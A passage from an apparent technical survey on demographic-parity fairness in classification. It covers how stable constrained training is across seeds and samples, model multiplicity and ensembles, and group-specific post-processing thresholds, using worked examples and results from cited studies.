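The bound now depends on the size of the small group. With the logistic loss, the second term equals the first when the penalty weight λ equals the group's share of the data. If the group makes up 5% of the data, a penalty weight of 0.05 doubles the bound.

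Wang, Wang and Liu (2022) derive a similar decomposition by a different method in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*. They approximate the effect of removing one training case by undoing one step of gradient descent. The effect is the sum of a part due to the predictive loss and λ times a part due to the parity term. Their formula requires a parity term that is a sum over individuals. With a signed linear surrogate, the parity part is scaled by λ/N_a for a member of group a and by λ/N_b for a member of group b, so the factor is 19 times as large for a member of a 5% minority as for a member of the majority. They also found that training only on the more influential cases could reduce unfairness, with some loss of accuracy.

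### What the regulariser did on Adult

Huang and Vishnoi set aside a fifth of Adult's 45,222 complete records for testing and drew 50 training sets, each containing 75% of the rest. They added the regulariser to three methods: the covariance constraint, the prejudice remover and a method by Goel and colleagues that penalises a weighted sum of logarithms. The table gives the lower group acceptance rate divided by the higher one, so 1 means equal rates.

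| Method | Attribute | β = 0 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance constraint | sex | 0.331 ± 0.041 | 0.495 ± 0.009 | 0.469 ± 0.009 |
| Covariance constraint | race | 0.577 ± 0.031 | 0.686 ± 0.015 | 0.761 ± 0.012 |
| Prejudice remover | sex | 0.266 ± 0.011 | 0.165 ± 0.008 | 0.128 ± 0.005 |
| Prejudice remover | race | 0.571 ± 0.019 | 0.302 ± 0.011 | 0.298 ± 0.015 |
| Goel and colleagues | sex | 0.275 ± 0.010 | 0.242 ± 0.004 | 0.234 ± 0.008 |
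| Goel and colleagues | race | 0.558 ± 0.020 | 0.690 ± 0.017 | 0.753 ± 0.013 |

The covariance constraint with sex improved on every measure except accuracy, which fell from 84.4% to 83.8% at β = 0.02. The ratio became higher and much steadier, and the number of flips fell from 70 to 25 of roughly 9,000 test cases. No method lost more than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

For the prejudice remover with sex, the ratio and its standard deviation both halved, so the ratio varied by about 4% of its average both before and after. Because a lower ratio is further from parity, a user who selected β by the standard deviation alone would have chosen the least equal classifier in the row. No method reached a ratio of 0.8 at any β.

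The flip count did not fall steadily as β rose. Huang and Vishnoi suggest that a classifier with smaller parameters can be more sensitive to the sample. Shrinking the weights brings everyone's score closer to the threshold, so a smaller change in score can reverse a decision.

The theorem doesn't explain the size of these improvements. Two of the training sets differed in about a quarter of their members, and summed over that many replacements, the bound allows a score to change by up to 12.5 at β = 0.02 and κ = 1. The experiment understates the variation between independent datasets because the training sets overlapped so much. For example, a simple average varies half as much, in standard deviation, across 75% samples from a common pool as it does across fresh samples of the same size.

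### Constraints that hold only in training

A classifier can satisfy a constraint on the training data but violate it on new people. Training looks for an accurate classifier among the many that satisfy the constraint, and some of these satisfy it only because of who happened to be in the sample. More flexible models allow more such classifiers.

In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) split the data between the two players of the Lagrangian game. They use one half to update the model's parameters and the other half to measure the violation and update the multipliers. The parameters can adapt to individual people in the first half, but the second half affects them only through a small number of multipliers.

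In theory, the error in the measured constraint then depends on the size of the second half, the number of constraints and the range of values that one person can contribute, but not on the complexity of the model. That range grows as a group shrinks. With 16,000 people in the second half, two conditions on the gap and 95% confidence, the worst-case bound on the error is about 0.10 for groups of equal size and 0.58 for a 5% minority. The ordinary sampling error of one fixed classifier with the 5% minority would be at most 0.018.

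Cotter and colleagues compared the method with one that used all the training data for both players, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The table gives the worst violation and the error rate on test data. A negative worst violation means the classifier met every constraint by some margin.

| Dataset | Violation: no constraint | Violation: one dataset | Violation: two datasets | Error: one dataset | Error: two datasets |
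|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities | 0.300 | 0.022 | −0.008 | 0.173 | 0.199 |
| Business records | 0.278 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.222 | 0.221 |
| Adult | 0.075 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.169 |
| COMPAS | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.353 | 0.378 |

Only the Adult experiment constrained acceptance rates, requiring each group's rate to be at least 80% of the overall rate. Splitting the data halved an already small violation but added 1.3 points of error. In the COMPAS experiment, the constraint was a form of equal opportunity. It held on the training data, but without the split it removed less than a fifth of the violation on test data. Cotter and colleagues had deliberately chosen a network too complex for this dataset, and the network's error was 0.22 in training and 0.35 in testing.

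Part of the extra error probably arises because the model learns from half as many people. One way to avoid halving the data is to train on all of it with a tighter tolerance, but finding the right margin also takes data that the model has not seen. Cotter and colleagues report averages but not how much the runs vary, so it is unclear whether the split makes individual runs more alike. The split may even harm results for a small group, because each half contains only half of its members.

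Large networks are more prone to this problem. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found that large networks overfit fairness objectives in face recognition and medical diagnosis. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) reports that, in that study, constrained networks could be less fair on test data than an unconstrained one. A stronger constraint reduced accuracy further without making the networks much fairer.

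One suggested cause is that the networks classify almost every training case correctly. All groups then have error rates near zero in training, so a penalty on differences in error rates has almost no effect. A demographic parity penalty still has an effect, because a network that fits every label of the twenty people has a gap of 0.4 in acceptance rates. But a flexible network can close that gap by memorising four qualified members of group a and rejecting only them, while still accepting similar people who were not in the training data.

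Cherepanova and colleagues also tried training without a constraint, then fine-tuning the whole network with a fairness penalty on held-out data. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning* instead favours fine-tuning only the last layer, which leaves far fewer parameters for memorising individuals.

### Samples with errors or missing people

Other methods try to make training reliable across a range of possible samples. *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) deals with data that over-represent some kinds of people. It estimates each person's chance of having entered the sample, allows for error in that estimate, and minimises the worst-case loss within that margin of error. It also enforces parity in the worst case, but through the covariance constraint, which limits only mean scores.

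*Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021) instead chooses which cases to train on, aiming to leave out cases with wrong labels while keeping the selection unbiased. Its method achieved better accuracy and fairness than the methods it was compared with, but it handles only errors in the outcome labels.

Errors in recorded group membership can distort a group's measured acceptance rate more when the group is small. Suppose 500 of 10,000 people belong to group b and the classifier accepts 100 of those 500, a rate of 20%. If someone records those 100 as members of group a, the measured rate for group b falls to zero, although only 1% of all the records are wrong.

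In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) studied the worst case, in which an adversary sees the whole sample and changes the recorded group for a share η of it. Their method adds a constraint that excludes classifiers whose measured fairness such changes could distort too much. With enough data, the resulting classifier's accuracy is within 2η of the best fair classifier's, and its ratio of acceptance rates falls short of its target by at most an amount proportional to η divided by a minimum level of acceptance in each group. They prove that a minimum of this kind is necessary, because no method can give useful guarantees for both accuracy and fairness if a group's acceptances can be arbitrarily rare. In a variety of settings on the COMPAS and Adult datasets, the method achieved a similar or better trade-off between accuracy and fairness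 than earlier methods.

### Rebalancing

For a fixed total number of people, 1/N_a + 1/N_b is smallest when the groups are equal in size. Yao and colleagues likewise conclude from their theory that a more balanced dataset improves both fairness and stability. The way the dataset is balanced matters a lot, as an example with 950 people from group a and 50 from group b shows.

| Change to the data | Different people in a | Different people in b | Largest standard deviation of the gap |
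|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 0.073 |
| Discard 900 members of a | 50 | 50 | 0.100 |
| Copy each member of b 19 times | 950 | 50 | 0.073 |
| Collect 50 more members of a | 1,000 | 50 | 0.072 |
| Collect 50 more members of b | 950 | 100 | 0.053 |
| Collect 900 more members of b | 950 | 950 | 0.023 |

Discarding people makes the estimate worse. Copying minority members adds no information about the group. It also multiplies each member's influence on the predictive loss by 19, so replacing one of them can change the classifier more than before. Of the changes in the table, only collecting data from the small group helps noticeably.

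Training on equal numbers from each group doesn't produce parity either. The twenty people are already split evenly, and the classifier without errors has a gap of 0.4. A method called reweighing goes further and weights each combination of group and label so that the two are statistically independent in the training data. Among the twenty people, the qualified members of a and the unqualified members of b get a weight of 0.71, and the other six people get 1.67. Qualified people then make up half of each group by weight. But every cell contains only qualified or only unqualified people, so a model that can score each cell separately still makes the same decisions. Reweighing can change decisions only where people with similar features have different outcomes, or where the model is too simple to separate them. It was also one of the methods that varied less in the German credit experiment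 after Schelter and colleagues tuned the classifier.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, treat group shares as something that may change after training. If b's share of the population is π, the overall acceptance rate is

r_a + π(r_b − r_a).

The overall acceptance rate is the same for every group share π only at parity. Otherwise, it can change by as much as the gap between the groups' acceptance rates. Demographic parity is therefore a kind of stability, but it applies to a finished classifier used on a new population rather than to a training method given a new sample. It also assumes that people within each group stay the same on average. Taturyan and colleagues train several classifiers on reweighted data and find the best mixture by solving a convex problem. Because the problem is convex, it has no poor local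 minima, but the estimates used in it still depend on how many members of the small group are in the sample.

Combining many models into an ensemble can also make the results depend less on particular people in the training data. In bagging, for example, each model learns from a different random resample of the data, and the ensemble combines their predictions by voting. A study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute evaluated each combination of methods 15 times. Ensembles without any fairness method made the fairness measures more stable but did not improve them on average.

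## Testing whether a trained classifier is stable

Training the same classifier many times can show which of these problems it has, provided that the runs differ in one respect at a time. The test also needs a matching set of runs without the parity term, because any model varies somewhat from run to run. Tomar found, for example, that hiding some people's group labels changed an audit's recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and another seed changed it even more often.

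### The procedure

1. Set aside a test set and use it for every run.
2. Draw several training samples from the remaining people.
3. On each sample, train with several seeds, both with and without the parity term. Keep the model, step sizes and stopping rule the same.
4. For each run, record the accuracy, the final objective, and the parity gap on training and test data. Also record how often the gap was outside the tolerance in the last tenth of training.
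5. For each pair of runs of the same method, count the flips.

Many published experiments change several things at once from one run to the next. In *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026), one seed controls both the initial weights and the split into training and test data. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) follows common practice by averaging 20 runs, each with a new 70/30 split. Such averages are useful for comparing methods, but the spread across runs combines the effects of the training sample, the test sample and the optimiser.

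Fixing a classifier's seed may not remove all the randomness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports different results from identical runs, even with the seeds of all three classifiers fixed, because the fairness tool had its own random state, which nobody had set. Running the same configuration twice can reveal this problem, since any prediction that flips between the two runs means that some source of randomness is still uncontrolled.

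### Dividing the variation between seed and sample

The numbers in this table are invented. They are parity gaps in percentage points for four training samples and three seeds.

| Training sample | Without parity term: seeds 1, 2, 3 | Mean | With parity term: seeds 1, 2, 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17, 19, 18 | 18 | −2, 4, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20, 21, 19 | 20 | 7, 1, 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 21, 19, 20 | 20 | 4, 7, 1 | 4 |
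| 4 | 22, 21, 23 | 22 | 7, 4, 10 | 7 |

The variance within a row comes from the seed. It is 1 in every row without the parity term and 9 in every row with it. The variance of the row means is 2.67 without the term and 6 with it, but this includes a third of the seed variance because each mean averages three runs. Subtracting that third leaves 2.33 and 3 as the variance due to the training sample.

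The parity term has therefore raised the seed variance from 1 to 9 and hardly changed the sample variance. Even this small design is enough to establish the increase in seed variance, since a ratio above about 4.4 would be unlikely by chance if the gaps are normally distributed. The difference between 2.33 and 3 is not meaningful, because each figure is based on only four row means.

The same calculation works for accuracy. For flips, compare pairs of runs that share a training sample with pairs that don't. The other records help to identify the cause:

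| What the runs show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Seeds matter more with the parity term, and final objectives differ | poor local minima |
| Many flips between seeds, but equal final objectives | rival solutions |
| The training sample matters, with or without the parity term | small groups or too little data |
| The training sample matters only with the parity term | a constraint that depends on a few people |
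| The gap keeps leaving the tolerance late in training | a multiplier that oscillates |
| The gap is within the tolerance in training but not on test data | overfitting of the constraint |
| The surrogate is near zero but the true gap is large in every run | a poor surrogate |
| The gap shrinks while the predictive loss becomes enormous | degeneracy |

These are starting points for further checks, and a run can have several problems at once. Results also depend on the training settings. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) varied the batch size, learning rate and network design for seven fairness methods, and the best method changed with the settings. With large batches and a high learning rate, most methods that had done well with other settings did not converge. A method that looks unstable should therefore be tried again with a lower learning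 rate.

### How little ten runs say

A standard deviation is itself an estimate. Suppose it comes out at 4.1 points, the figure from Friedler and colleagues' ten splits for the covariance constraint. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true value depends on the number of runs as follows:

| Independent runs | 95% interval for a measured 4.1 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 to 25.8 |
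| 5 | 2.5 to 11.8 |
| 10 | 2.8 to 7.5 |
| 30 | 3.3 to 5.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 to 4.8 |

With ten runs per method, the larger standard deviation must be about twice the smaller for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Many of the differences in spread that papers report are smaller than that.

The normal approximation is also optimistic for a method that usually works but occasionally fails badly. If one run in twenty fails, ten runs have a 60% chance of including no failures.

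Overlapping training sets, such as Huang and Vishnoi's 75% samples from one pool, make a classifier look more stable than it would across independent samples. Doubling the measured standard deviation (dividing it by √(1 − 0.75)) corrects this for a quantity that behaves like a simple average, but a classifier may not behave that way. Drawing separate training sets avoids the overlap but leaves fewer people in each. Bootstrapping, which draws a sample of the original size with replacement, is a common compromise.

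Researchers who train a classifier dozens of times can also easily publish the run with the smallest gap in acceptance rates. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers on equally good models that behave differently. They warn that searching among such models can satisfy a fairness measure without serving its purpose, and that this can happen unintentionally through overfitting to the measure. Researchers can guard against this by stating the selection rule before training and testing the chosen model on people whose data wasn't used to choose it.

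### A steady gap can hide unsteady decisions

Suppose the test set has 1,000 people from each group, and 200 in each group are so close to the threshold that each run independently accepts each of them with probability one half. The parity gap then has a standard deviation of only one percentage point across runs, because most of the changes cancel out. Yet two runs disagree about 200 of the 2,000 people on average. A parity term can increase this contrast between a stable gap and unstable individual decisions, because it constrains the gap but doesn't determine who is accepted.

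In *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023), Krco, Laugel and colleagues compared fair models with an unconstrained one over ten runs. The methods had similar accuracy and fairness. The table shows the percentage of decisions each method changed on the Adult dataset.

| Method | Changed in an average run | Changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reductions | 18.89 | 0.06 |
| Adversary | 11.55 | 4.15 |
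| Deterministic adjustment after training | 11.17 | 11.17 |

Almost nobody had their decision changed every time by the reductions method. This is probably partly because the method picks a classifier at random for each decision, so its results would vary even if training were perfectly repeatable. The adversary's figures are therefore better evidence about training itself.

Cooper and colleagues measured the same problem in models without a fairness constraint. In Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, the measure is self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a given person. If B₁ of B models accept the person and B₀ reject them, it is

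1 − 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1)).

It equals 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. Its average over the test set is 1 minus the average share of cases whose predictions change between two runs.

One study trained 101 models on bootstrap samples for each of ten splits into training and test data. It measured self-consistency, the probability that two of these models make the same prediction about a person. With random forests (collections of decision trees) on the COMPAS dataset, about half the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least 18% of the models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so their predictions effectively depended on chance differences between the samples. On the Adult dataset, most people were above 0.9, but decisions about men were less consistent than decisions about women.

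Decisions can be less consistent for one group than for another even when the optimiser works correctly. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) derives the chance that a person's decision flips between equally accurate models. This chance depends on properties of the dataset and on how uncertain the person's outcome is, so decisions can flip more often in a group with more borderline cases. The calculation covers every possible assignment of decisions with the required accuracy, including many that no real training method would produce.

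In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained ten ordinary models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and then applied several fairness methods to them. On 50,000 records from a Brazilian university entrance exam, the unfairness measure fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. With the reductions method and one other, scores became more consistent across seeds for half of the people and much less consistent for the other half. In a similar experiment on American high-school students, the prediction was close to a coin flip for about 20% of them.

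The unfairness measure was a form of equalised odds, so these results are only indirect evidence about demographic parity. The spread of scores also exaggerates the change somewhat. Long and colleagues observed that their fair models gave scores close to 0 or 1. A move from 0.49 to 0.51 and a move from 0.1 to 0.9 both reverse the decision, but the larger move adds far more to the spread. Counting reversed decisions would give a better comparison.

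### How much of the variation the constraint causes

A constraint can make runs differ more, even though it rules out some classifiers, because it raises the lowest achievable error and so leaves more room for disagreement. Two classifiers that each err on a share e of the people can disagree about at most 2e of them, because one of the two must be wrong wherever they disagree. The two parity solutions for the twenty people reach this limit, with four errors each and eight disagreements. Long and colleagues give a single-threshold example in which a fairness constraint replaces one best threshold with two.

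Experiments mostly point the same way. Ganesh and colleagues measured ambiguity, the share of people about whom at least two of the runs with similar accuracy disagree. These are some of their 2024 results, where the last two columns are Folktables tasks:

| Method | Adult | Bank | German | COMPAS | Income | Mobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
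| Penalty on the parity gap | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| HSIC | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Adversary | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The parity penalty increased ambiguity on all ten datasets in the study, by between 0.01 and 0.13. On most of them, the increase was smaller than the unconstrained model's ambiguity. The adversary usually increased it by much more. The prejudice remover reduced ambiguity on some datasets and nearly tripled it on another.

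Ambiguity can only stay the same or rise as the comparison includes more models. The experiments used three penalty weights for each fairness method, while unconstrained training has no such weight. If the comparison pooled runs with different weights, part of the increase in ambiguity came from changing the weight rather than from instability at any one weight.

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), how much the results varied also depended heavily on the method. On CelebA, the standard deviation of an equalised-odds score was 0.58 points without a constraint and 0.71 with resampling, but 5.76 with GapReg, which penalises the difference between groups.

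A fairness constraint can also make a classifier more sensitive to its training data, because each training case then affects the classifier through the fairness term as well as the loss, as in Wang and colleagues' decomposition. In *Constraint-Aware Influence Estimation in Deep Constrained Learning* (2026), a method that counts both effects was better at finding harmful training images than methods that count only the loss.

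There is also evidence against a large effect. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied 17,542 releases from prisons in Catalonia. They searched for simple scoring models with small differences in error rates between groups and found 78 that performed about equally well. On average, two of these models agreed about 91% of people. With an error rate of 35%, roughly that of their ordinary scoring models, average agreement could in principle have been as low as 54%.

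Singh and Castillo suggest that the additional requirements on error rates and on the direction of each feature's effect may have narrowed the choice of models. They did not repeat the search without those requirements, so this is a conjecture. All 78 models agreed for nearly 70% of the people, and the prediction for the rest depends on which model is chosen.

A constraint can also leave the spread of the parity gap unchanged. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, imposing independence on the Adult dataset reduced the gap to 0.01 but left its standard deviation at 0.01.

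Cooper and colleagues make the strongest opposing claim. They argue that once the variation between models is averaged out, most benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness method. For logistic regression on COMPAS, for instance, the groups' false-positive rates differed by 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. This is a serious objection to studies that report an improvement in error rates from a few runs. It doesn't apply to demographic parity on Adult, where the gap of 0.24 barely varies between seeds and so can't be due to chance in training.

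*Bias Begins with Data* (2025) compared fairness methods across many datasets and found that they often changed accuracy and fairness scores by 0.01 or less relative to plain logistic regression. A difference of that size between random seeds would be enough to reverse the conclusion about whether a method helped.

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from measuring different things. Cooper and colleagues changed the training data, whereas Long and colleagues kept it fixed and changed the seed. A 2025 review by Ganesh and colleagues draws this distinction, calling sensitivity to the data "variance" and separating it from model multiplicity. An unconstrained model can have large variance, and adding a constraint can still increase multiplicity. On the present evidence, small groups and limited data account for much of the variation in measured gaps. A parity requirement often makes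 models disagree more about individuals, though how much more depends heavily on the method.

### Averaging and abstaining

Averaging the scores of several models makes the result depend less on any one run. Long and colleagues combined up to 30 fair models. Their ensembles needed 30 models on the Brazilian data, and 17 on the high-school data, for their scores to vary no more than those of single unconstrained models. Their theorem requires far more models, about 880 in each ensemble, to guarantee with 95% probability that two ensembles' scores for a given person differ by less than 0.1.

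The ensembles in these experiments remained fair, but Long and colleagues note that nothing guarantees this. The example of the twenty people shows how combining fair runs can produce an unfair result. Suppose three runs aim for a gap of at most 0.10. One rejects A1, one rejects A2, and one accepts B3, with every other decision correct. Their gaps are 0, 0.1 and 0.1. In a majority vote, A1 and A2 each get two votes out of three and B3 gets only one, so the vote accepts exactly the qualified people and the gap is 0.4. Each run had met the limit by making different errors, and the vote removed those errors. Anyone who combines models should measure the gap again afterwards.

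Voting also does little for a person about whom the models are evenly split, because a few different runs could change the majority. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the ensemble abstain when self-consistency is below a chosen level, such as 0.75, and leave those cases for someone else to decide. With random forests on COMPAS, the ensemble would have abstained on almost half the defendants. Combining models that are themselves ensembles reduces the number of abstentions but gives up some of the accuracy gain. On Adult, the error rate was 17% for single models, 8% for the cases decided by an ensemble of single models, and 14% for those decided by an ensemble of ensembles. The ensemble of single models would have been wrong about nearly 40% of the people on whom it abstained.

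Abstaining can hide a parity gap without closing it. If half the runs on the twenty people reject A1 and the other half accept B1, the ensemble abstains on both cells. It accepts three of the six remaining people in each group, so the gap is zero. If a reviewer then correctly accepts A1 and rejects B1, the gap returns to 0.4. Abstention rates can also differ between groups, as they did on Adult, where the simple version abstained more often for men. The parity gap should therefore be calculated from the final decisions about everyone.

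Another way to settle disagreements between models is to choose the outcome that favours the person. Singh and Castillo gave each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigned. This raised accuracy on the test set to 71.2%, from 64.6% with their ordinary scoring model, partly because most people do not return to prison. The rule gives the same result each time for a fixed set of models, and they defend it by the legal principle of deciding doubtful cases in the defendant's favour. But it raises the acceptance rate most in the group the models disagree about most, so it can widen or narrow the parity gap.

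## Equalising acceptance rates after training

A user can also train a classifier for accuracy alone and then give each group its own acceptance threshold, chosen so that the acceptance rates match. This method, called post-processing, needs no surrogate because the thresholds act directly on the yes-or-no decisions, and it needs no multiplier that has to settle during training.

### Deriving the thresholds

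Let q be the probability that a person is qualified, given their features and group. Accepting the person is an error with probability 1 − q, and rejecting them is an error with probability q.

Suppose both groups must have the same acceptance rate r. Accepting the people with the highest q in each group minimises the expected number of errors. If the classifier accepted someone with q = 0.4 and rejected someone in the same group with q = 0.6, swapping the two decisions would leave the rate unchanged and lower the expected number of errors by 0.4.

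This leaves only r to choose. Let T_a and T_b be the values of q for the last person accepted in each group, and p_a and p_b the groups' shares of the population. As r rises, the expected error rate changes at the rate

1 − 2(p_a·T_a + p_b·T_b).

Both thresholds fall as r rises, so this expression can only increase. The error rate is therefore a convex function of r, with no poor local minima, and it is lowest where the weighted average of the two thresholds is one half. All such pairs have the form

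T_a = ½ + t/(2p_a) and T_b = ½ − t/(2p_b)

for a single number t. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove that this form is also optimal when the user allows a tolerance ε. The parity gap never rises as t increases, so repeated halving finds the smallest adjustment that brings the gap within ε. SearchFair looks for λ in a similar way, but it has to retrain the classifier at every step, whereas here each step only recounts the acceptances.

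As the tolerance tightens, one group's threshold only rises and the other's only falls. This is consistent with Nachum and Jiang's proof that slack-consistency is possible when the scores are true probabilities. The smaller group's threshold moves further. For example, if group b makes up 5% of the population and t = 0.02, the thresholds are about 0.51 for a and 0.30 for b.

### A lottery for the twenty people

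Among the twenty people, q is 1 for the qualified and 0 for the unqualified. A common acceptance rate such as 0.5 requires accepting only some of the people in a cell, so the classifier must be allowed to choose at random among people with identical features.

| Common rate | Errors in a | Errors in b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
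| 0.8 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Every common acceptance rate from 0.3 to 0.7 gives four expected errors. Within this range, each increase that accepts one more qualified person in a also accepts one more unqualified person in b, so the total stays the same. The two rival solutions are the ends of the range.

Equalising acceptance rates after training avoids the risk of an optimiser getting stuck, but the user still has to choose the common rate explicitly. The best rate is 0.3 if accepting an unqualified person is worse than rejecting a qualified one, and 0.7 if it is less bad.

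At an acceptance rate of 0.5, the classifier could accept everyone in A2 and B2, and two of the four people in each of A1 and B1. Choosing exactly two people at random from each of A1 and B1 keeps the gap at zero, whereas tossing a coin for each of the eight would give the gap a standard deviation of 0.14. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) includes a random choice of this kind in its rule for people exactly at a threshold. Such ties are rare with continuous features, but when they occur, *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) points out that the best decisions at the threshold are generally not unique.

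Thresholds can't remove differences between seeds in how the trained model ranks people. The thresholds also depend on the sample used to set them. If a threshold meant to accept 30% of a small group is set using 100 of its members, the acceptance rate among new members has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. More data is easier to find for this step than for training, because measuring an acceptance rate doesn't require knowing who is qualified.

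### A comparison of 11,000 models

The derivation assumes that the classifier knows q, but real classifiers only estimate it, so training with a parity requirement might still give better results. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested this in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They used five Folktables tasks, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each, and a medical survey of about 49,000 people. Race was the sensitive attribute, usually with four groups.

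They compared 20 methods. Four were ordinary models: gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The others combined these models with two ways of altering the data or three ways of constraining training, including both versions of the reductions method. They ran each method 50 times with randomly chosen settings, producing 1,000 models for each of 11 evaluations.

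Comparing constrained models directly can be misleading, because they may differ in both the accuracy of their underlying scores and the strictness of their fairness limits. Cruz and Hardt therefore first "unprocessed" every model by choosing the group thresholds that maximised its accuracy without any fairness limit. They then adjusted the thresholds of the most accurate unprocessed model to meet a range of fairness limits. On every dataset, this model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals.

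The thresholds took seconds to compute once the scores were available, while the reductions method took 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary gradient boosting. The models trained with constraints also varied widely in how closely they met those constraints.

But in three of the five main Folktables evaluations, the most accurate model was produced by a fairness method and then had only its thresholds reset, so those methods had evidently not damaged the scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may explain why some of them gained accuracy. The comparison also did not include an adversary, a kernel penalty, images or text.

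The fairness criterion was equalised odds, so the result does not directly show that thresholds are best for demographic parity, but there is a good argument that it extends to that case. Suppose the estimates of q are wrong by d on average. A comparison of two classifiers based on these estimates can misjudge the difference in their error rates by at most 2d, because each person on whom the classifiers disagree contributes at most twice the error in that person's q. The best thresholds on the estimated scores therefore have an error rate at most 2d higher than the best possible classifier that meets the same parity limit. If d is 0.01, no training method can do better by more than two percentage points. Cruz and Hardt believe that gradient boosting comes close to the true probabilities on tabular data. If so, d is small, and thresholds are close to the best possible method for equalising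 acceptance rates too.

More direct evidence comes from *Where to Intervene?* (2026), which measured the parity gap and found better trade-offs with post-processing than with constrained training. Its models learned from artificial data generated to protect privacy, which may have disadvantaged constrained training. Combining the two approaches doesn't seem to help much. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), training with a fairness requirement and then adjusting the outputs generally gave results between those of the two methods used separately.

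### Several classes at once

With several classes, the user needs a threshold for every combination of class and group, and these thresholds can be difficult to find. *Set to Be Fair* (Cohen, Denis and Hebiri, 2025) studies classifiers that may return several candidate labels for one person. It requires each label to appear at the same rate in every group and fixes the average number of labels per person.

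Their direct method finds all the thresholds together by solving a convex problem, but the optimiser became numerically unstable as the error approached zero and sometimes violated the constraints. A likely reason is that the objective has kinks, while the algorithm assumes a smooth function. The instability arose during the search for thresholds, after the classifier had been trained.

A two-step alternative avoids the optimiser. It first chooses one threshold for everyone that gives the right average number of labels, and records how often each label appears. It then sets each group's thresholds to reproduce those frequencies, which only requires sorting the scores. The method was more stable, and faster when there were many classes, but its results worsened somewhat when the label sets were large.

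The two-step method meets the constraints but may make more errors than necessary. The accept-or-reject version would keep the unconstrained classifier's overall acceptance rate and apply it to both groups. Suppose the groups are equal in size and everyone in a has q = 0.9 while everyone in b has q = 0.3. The unconstrained classifier accepts all of a and none of b, so the two-step method accepts half of each group and has an error rate of 50%. Accepting everyone would also equalise the acceptance rates, with an error rate of 40%. An employer with a fixed number of places might still prefer the two-step answer, because it doesn't change how many people are accepted.

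Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, make the problem smooth by replacing each sharp threshold with a lottery. With two classes and a recorded attribute, the probability of acceptance becomes

1/(1 + e^(−c(q − T))),

where T is the group's threshold and c is the steepness. The thresholds come from a smooth convex problem with one multiplier per constraint. The gradient of its objective with respect to a multiplier is the constraint violation with its sign reversed, so an optimiser that stops close to a solution has also nearly met the constraints. If it reaches the exact solution and the estimates of q are correct, the lottery adds at most about 1.4/c to the error rate, or 0.7 percentage points at c = 200.

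Chzhen and colleagues argue that the randomness becomes negligible as the steepness grows. This is true if few people are close to a threshold, but not for the twenty people. With a tolerance close to zero, the method accepts each qualified member of a with a probability of about 5/7 and each unqualified member of b with a probability of about 2/7, however large c is. The sigmoid surrogate gave the same probabilities, but accepting people at random with those probabilities closes the true gap on average. It also leaves fourteen people's outcomes to chance.

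The same framework can limit how many decisions differ from those of an existing classifier, so someone who retrains a model every year could use this limit alongside the parity constraint to directly control changes between versions. Any arbitrary choices in the first version would then tend to persist. The published experiments are small, with about 2,000 cases from each of two datasets and ten repetitions. In them, the method performed about as well as existing software.

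### Using the attribute at decision time

Group-specific thresholds treat people with the same prospects differently. With the thresholds of 0.51 and 0.30 from the earlier example, an applicant with q = 0.4 is accepted in group b and rejected in group a. Some people consider this discrimination in itself. Others reply that demographic parity always requires such unequal treatment when the groups' qualification rates differ, and that separate thresholds only make it visible.

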